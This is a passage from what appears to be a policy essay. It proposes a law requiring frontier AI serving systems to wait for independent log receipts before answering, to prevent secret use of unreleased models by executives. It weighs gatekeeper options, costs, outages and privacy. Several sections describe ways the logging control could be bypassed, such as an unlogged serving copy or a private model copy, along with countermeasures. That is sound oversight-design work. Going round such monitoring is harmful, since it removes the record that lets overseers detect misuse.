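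The fourth depends on what the gatekeeper has to check. Zittrain explains that Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on a simple test, from chaperones, who know a client well and watch over complicated dealings. Checking for a log receipt is a bouncer's job, because the gatekeeper only has to confirm that an entry has been accepted into a log, not judge whether a plan to lobby a regulator is sinister.

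Wrongdoers can often avoid a strict gatekeeper by finding a laxer one, as when a money launderer refused by one bank tries another. Huang argues in a University of Chicago dissertation that this gives each bank a reason to be stricter than its rivals, and that all of them may end up stricter than is good for society. Some banks have left Caribbean countries to avoid money-laundering risk, and honest customers lose services when banks withdraw.

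Other gatekeepers fail because the client pays them. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the law professor John Coffee blamed a growing conflict between gatekeepers' duty to monitor their client and their interest in its fees. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) adds that gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing, and may leave gaps when several share a job. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) recommends that authorities stop treating companies leniently for relying on outside experts unless those experts face a real threat of liability, or at least work transparently.

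A statute could assign the refusal of unlogged AI use in four ways.

| Who refuses | What they can see | Would this stop the executive? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own serving system | The account, the model and the full request | Yes, unless someone at the company bypasses it |
| An outside company that supplies computing power or sign-ins | Machines and data traffic, or the start of each session | Only if every route to the model depends on that company |
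| Courts and agencies that receive documents | The finished document | No |
| A licensing authority | Reports and totals from the log | Probably not |

### The developer's system waits for a receipt

A serving system is the software that takes a user's request, passes it to the model and returns the answer. A law could require this system to hold each request until independent logs had accepted an entry. If the executive in the test case sent a request to the unreleased model at nine in the evening, the system would not pass it to the model until the logs had accepted the entry.

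1. **Request.** The executive types a question. The serving system confirms who has signed in and notes the time, the model version and the account's permissions.
2. **Entry.** The system encrypts this record and sends a copy to a custodian outside the company. It also computes a fingerprint of the record.
3. **Receipt.** The system sends the fingerprint to three logs run by different organisations. Each log writes it to storage that survives a power cut and returns a signed receipt.
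4. **Answer.** The system checks the signatures. If it has at least two valid receipts, it passes the question to the model. Otherwise the executive sees an error message.

The fingerprint would be

f = H(r, user, time, model version, permissions, question)

where H is a hash function and r is a long random number that the system stores with the encrypted record. Without r, an outsider could guess a short question, compute its fingerprint and see whether it matched.

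The answer needs a log entry too. The system could log it as soon as the model finished writing, and hold the next question until that entry was confirmed. A crash would then lose the record of at most one answer.

The serving system has to compute the fingerprint itself, because a log that receives only fingerprints would accept one made from an invented question. It also matters who keeps the text, because if the company deleted the only copy, the fingerprint would show that a record had existed but nobody could recover what it said.

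Even with independent logs, the developer would still control the system meant to refuse its unlogged use. Its engineers could run a second copy of the serving system that skipped the logs, whereas a certificate authority cannot switch off the check in Chrome. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) acknowledge in *Agent Flight Recorder* that their prototype, which records what AI agents do, has this limit and makes no entry for an action that bypasses it.

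They suggest, as a partial remedy for future work, running the recording software in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can produce signed evidence of which program it is running. An outsider could detect a modified program by comparing that evidence with a published version. For a frontier developer, the law could also require the model's parameters to stay encrypted except inside a system that has passed this check. An executive would then need a second, unprotected copy of the model to avoid the log, and making one would probably take several skilled people.

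### What the wait costs

Two research prototypes give an idea of the delay. For *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) built a program that checks each AI request against a policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. The main test used four parallel workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes, roughly a page of text.

| What the caller waits for | Median wait | Requests per second |
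|---|---|---|
| The policy check alone | about 0.001 milliseconds | about 1.7 million |
| A signed record that a crash could still erase | 0.14 milliseconds | about 27,000 |
| A signed record synchronised to storage | 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

A refusal law would have to require the synchronised record. Given a choice, a developer would have a strong reason to prefer the much faster option in the second row, and a well-timed power failure could then erase the evidence after the model had answered. Beshane's receipts show which kind of record the caller has, so the serving system could reject the weaker kind automatically.

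Requests spent most of the 16 milliseconds in a queue, because the prototype writes synchronised records one at a time to keep them in order. The median wait rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight, while the total rate hardly changed. At 242 requests a second, one computer could record about 21 million requests a day, which would be ample for a company's senior staff. It would also have covered the 133 million contractor exchanges that went through while Anthropic's blocking and logging were off. Those averaged about five a second over eleven months, although peaks would have been higher.

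Bindschaedler and colleagues found that recording an event took a median of about 0.05 milliseconds and 512 bytes of storage. They group events into batches and periodically publish a 32-byte fingerprint of each batch on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. With 100 events in a batch, they estimate that publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap network. But the agent acts without waiting for publication. At one event a second, up to 100 seconds of activity would not yet be protected by a published fingerprint, and the agent would keep acting during a network failure. The prototype therefore supports the claim that tamper-evident records take little time, storage or money, but it does not show how much disruption a refusal would cause.

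Each team ran its timing tests on a single computer without a live frontier model. Neither measured how long a round trip to an independent log takes. Beshane used a single simple text-matching policy, and the prototype accepts whatever user identity and time the caller supplies. The other team mostly used artificial workloads, though it also replayed 38 events from real coding agents.

A trip to a log on the same continent typically takes some tens of milliseconds, so the full wait might be around a tenth of a second. That matters little to a person typing questions, but an AI agent that made 10,000 calls one after another would lose about 17 minutes. For such tasks, the law could accept a single receipt issued before the task began, provided that the system logged each call as it went and stopped if it could no longer do so.

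### An outside company withholds service

Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies. A law could forbid those companies to run a frontier model unless its serving system had passed an outside check and was collecting receipts. A developer's chief executive cannot dismiss the cloud company's engineers, so this arrangement has the independence that the first one lacks. EU brokers have a similar duty to refuse clients who lack an identifier.

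A cloud company can usually see which machines are busy and how much data enters and leaves them, but it does not normally read the prompts. It might confirm that the approved system was running but miss a conversation that bypassed it. A separate sign-in company would see a session start only if the executive used its sign-in. An outside party could also hold the key that decrypts the model's parameters and withhold it from any machine without an approved serving system. But once a machine had loaded the model, the key holder could do nothing until the next restart.

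Each of these companies would also be refusing a frontier developer that may be one of its largest customers. Huang reports that Coffee proposed tying gatekeepers' penalties to their annual revenue, so that they would lose more by ignoring violations. A large fine on the developer is not enough to keep the cloud company careful. If the cloud company pays only when a regulator catches the developer, doubling the developer's fine while halving inspections makes the cloud company less likely to get caught, and on Huang's analysis it will put less effort into refusing.

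The rule would have to bind every cloud company that could run the model, or the developer could move to one that allowed unlogged sessions. A developer that owns its data centres may have no outside supplier able to refuse a session. For such developers, lawmakers would have to create an independent sign-in company or key holder.

### Unlogged work has no legal effect

Courts and government agencies could refuse documents prepared with a frontier model if they lacked a log receipt. As with Italy's invoices, people could still do the work, but the result would have no legal standing.

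Such a rule could therefore constrain officials but not the executive. Judges could decline to apply an emergency decree that a minister had drafted using a model without a receipt, but they would have to know that the minister had used AI, and the minister could retype the text and say nothing. A law could require a signed declaration with every decree, but a false declaration would lead only to a penalty after someone discovered it.

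Automatic invalidity could also hurt the people Kraakman wanted to protect. If a welfare clerk used a model and the receipt was missing, a pensioner might lose a benefit through no fault of their own. A narrower rule would let the person affected challenge the decision, while leaving favourable decisions valid. This rule would be most useful when applied to decrees, appointments and orders to use force.

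### A licence that depends on logging

A developer might need a licence to operate frontier models, and the licence could lapse if proof of logging stopped arriving. Each hour, the developer would send the authority the latest fingerprint from its log and the number of new entries from each group of users. The authority could compare these totals with the computing power the developer used.

This would work well for detecting large gaps. The authority would probably have noticed within a day that tens of thousands of Anthropic's contractors were using models without producing any log entries. But if a developer handles a million sessions a day and the authority can estimate the total only to within 1%, 10,000 sessions could be missing without raising suspicion, which is far more than the executive needs.

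The authority would also hesitate to suspend a developer whose customers could not do without its service, a problem the FDA faced with Hisun's cancer-drug ingredients. Suspending only internal use would be easier, because customers would keep their access.

A licence alone would not stop a computer from running a model, and neither would the disclosure condition in the FRONTIER Act bill. A licence could become a technical control if the model needed a new signed permit from the authority every day. But the authority could then shut off the model for the whole company, which is much more power than a logging rule requires.

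The first arrangement is therefore the best starting point, because the serving system is the only one of the four that has access to each request it handles before the model answers. It needs support from outside the company: independent logs to issue the receipts, an outside party to control the model's decryption keys, and inspectors to look for copies of the model running elsewhere.

### What exists so far

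Some of these parts are already law and others exist only in research software. The complete arrangement is an inference from them.

| Element | Status |
|---|---|
| A duty to refuse a transaction that lacks a required record | In law for prescription drugs, some securities trades and invoices |
| A duty to build AI systems that can keep logs | In EU law for high-risk systems, applying from December 2027 at the earliest |
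| A signed receipt that the system returns only after a durable write | A prototype tested on one computer |
| A log that holds fingerprints while the encrypted text stays elsewhere | Prototypes |
| Remote checks that the recording software is unmodified | The technology exists, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave its use in their recorder to future work |
| A duty on a frontier developer's system to wait for outside receipts, even for its chief executive | An inference, with no known law or working system |
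| Loss of legal effect, or of a licence, for unlogged frontier AI use | An inference from invoice and licensing rules |

### Outages and emergencies

A refusal rule turns a failure of the log into a failure of the model. With only one log that worked 99.9% of the time, the model would be unavailable for nearly nine hours a year. The arrangement described above needs receipts from two of three logs, so it stops only when at least two are down. If each fails independently with probability p, the chance of that at any moment is

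3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.001 this is about three in a million, or roughly a minute and a half per year. Real failures are often connected, as when several logs use the same software or network provider, so the true figure would be higher. A log can restart quickly. Beshane's prototype reopened and checked 100,000 records in about a second.

A developer under cyberattack may lose its connection to the outside logs just when its security team needs the model to find the intruder. The law could allow the team to keep using the model with a local log and send the entries out when the connection returns, much as Brazilian sellers may ship goods before the tax authority receives the invoice.

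An emergency exception is also the provision an executive could most obviously abuse. It should therefore expire within hours and cover only security staff named in advance. It should exclude the company's leaders, who would suffer little from losing access for an afternoon. Two people would have to approve its use, and the system would notify the board and an outside body before giving its first answer without a receipt. If the log recorded waivers, as Ojewale and colleagues propose, it would also show who had declared the emergency and why.

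### Models outside the covered system

Zittrain writes that when file-sharing networks stopped relying on central websites, authorities could no longer find a company to shut down. He expected them to turn to the software's developers, who might have to write programs that someone could recall or disable after installation. AI models whose parameters anyone can download present the same difficulty, because users can run them on their own machines without a log. Preventing this would require intrusive control over private computers.

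A law aimed at leaders does not have to cover downloadable models. A leader gains the greatest advantage from a model that nobody else has, and such models run on large computer systems that a few companies control. A downloadable model may still help a plotter, but the journalists, officials and rivals who might oppose the plot can use it too.

The more serious gap is a private copy of an unreleased model. Encryption would make one harder to create, and inspectors could look for it in records of how the company trained and stored its models. Ojewale and colleagues' proposed audit trail covers training runs, released versions and later use. If it also covered unreleased versions, an inspector could list the models that should exist and check that each one ran only behind the approved system. The inspector could still miss a copy on machines they did not know about, and bills for computing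 power might be the only clue.

### Confidential research

Developers have good reasons to keep research private. A competitor could learn from a record of prompts which training method a team was testing, and an attacker could learn how to get dangerous instructions out of a model. A broad research exemption would protect this information but would also exempt the unreleased models that concern Forethought, because they are almost always part of a research project.

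Fingerprints protect most of a record's content, but its size can still give something away. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) gives a medical example in which unusually large records may indicate imaging data or long clinical notes. Kao's prototype makes every piece of evidence the same size. Log operators could still see the number and timing of entries, so a sudden rise might reveal that a new model had finished training. A developer could hide this by sending meaningless entries at a steady rate, as long as it marked them as meaningless in the encrypted records.

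### Who controls the logs

Anyone who can withhold logging receipts can stop a developer from using its own models. A government that ran the logs could do this to a company it disliked, perhaps just before an election. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, developers have reason to take this risk seriously.

A log operator that receives only fingerprints cannot pick out sessions by topic or user, but it can see which developer submitted them. The law could require operators to sign any correctly formed entry and let a developer go to court quickly if one refused. It could also recognise several independently controlled logs, such as one answerable to the courts and another run by a university. More logs would make it harder to cut off a developer, but also easier for a dishonest developer to find two whose operators will sign a receipt and discard the entry. Regular audits of the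 logs would therefore be necessary, as they are for certificates.

Someone also has to decide which logs count. Google and Apple decide this for their browsers, but a statute would need a body that neither the developers nor the president or prime minister could dismiss at will. That independence is difficult to guarantee, especially for the government's own use of AI, because a president's agencies could both use the AI and choose the logs unless Congress kept that choice for itself.

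### Privacy and the OpenAI preservation order

A dispute over ChatGPT shows how the purpose of a chat log can change. The New York Times and other news organisations, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted its chat logs as evidence. In January 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, rejected a request to make OpenAI preserve them all and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI did not say it would do either. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if users asked for their deletion or privacy laws required it.

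In a court filing, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), OpenAI called the order to preserve user data "sweeping, unprecedented" and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the challenge on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

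The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and developers who used the models through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says it did not affect Enterprise and Edu customers, or businesses with an agreement that OpenAI would retain nothing. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. While the order was in force, the company stored the covered chats separately, and only a small legal and security team could open them.

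The two sides then negotiated an end to OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve data. On 9 October 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which ended the duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan write in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that the agreement excluded data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and required OpenAI to keep preserving data from certain listed accounts.

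Other orders required OpenAI to hand over logs. In January 2026, Stein upheld an order to produce 20 million chats, rejecting OpenAI's privacy objection and its offer to search for only the relevant conversations, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that satisfied the court. The sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the parties could use the material. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied. In March, Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

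The preservation order mostly affected ordinary users and spared many institutional customers. A refusal law aimed at leaders could instead apply to the few hundred or few thousand people with privileged access and leave everyone else free to delete their chats. The law should also specify who may read the records and for what purpose, and bar their use in unrelated lawsuits. Otherwise, a log created to detect a coup could become evidence in a copyright case or an employment dispute.

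Publishing only fingerprints would protect the text from the public and the log operators, but not from auditors or courts that obtained the encryption keys. In the system Bindschaedler and colleagues designed, each event has its own key, so an auditor who needs three conversations out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. They concede that this works only if the audit is cooperative. A court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read everything in it.

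Destroying the keys would make old conversations unreadable while leaving the fingerprints in place. This could help a company delete personal data on schedule, although Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim it would satisfy EU privacy law. An executive could use the same method to destroy evidence, so the custodian, not the company, would have to hold the keys until the legal retention period ended.
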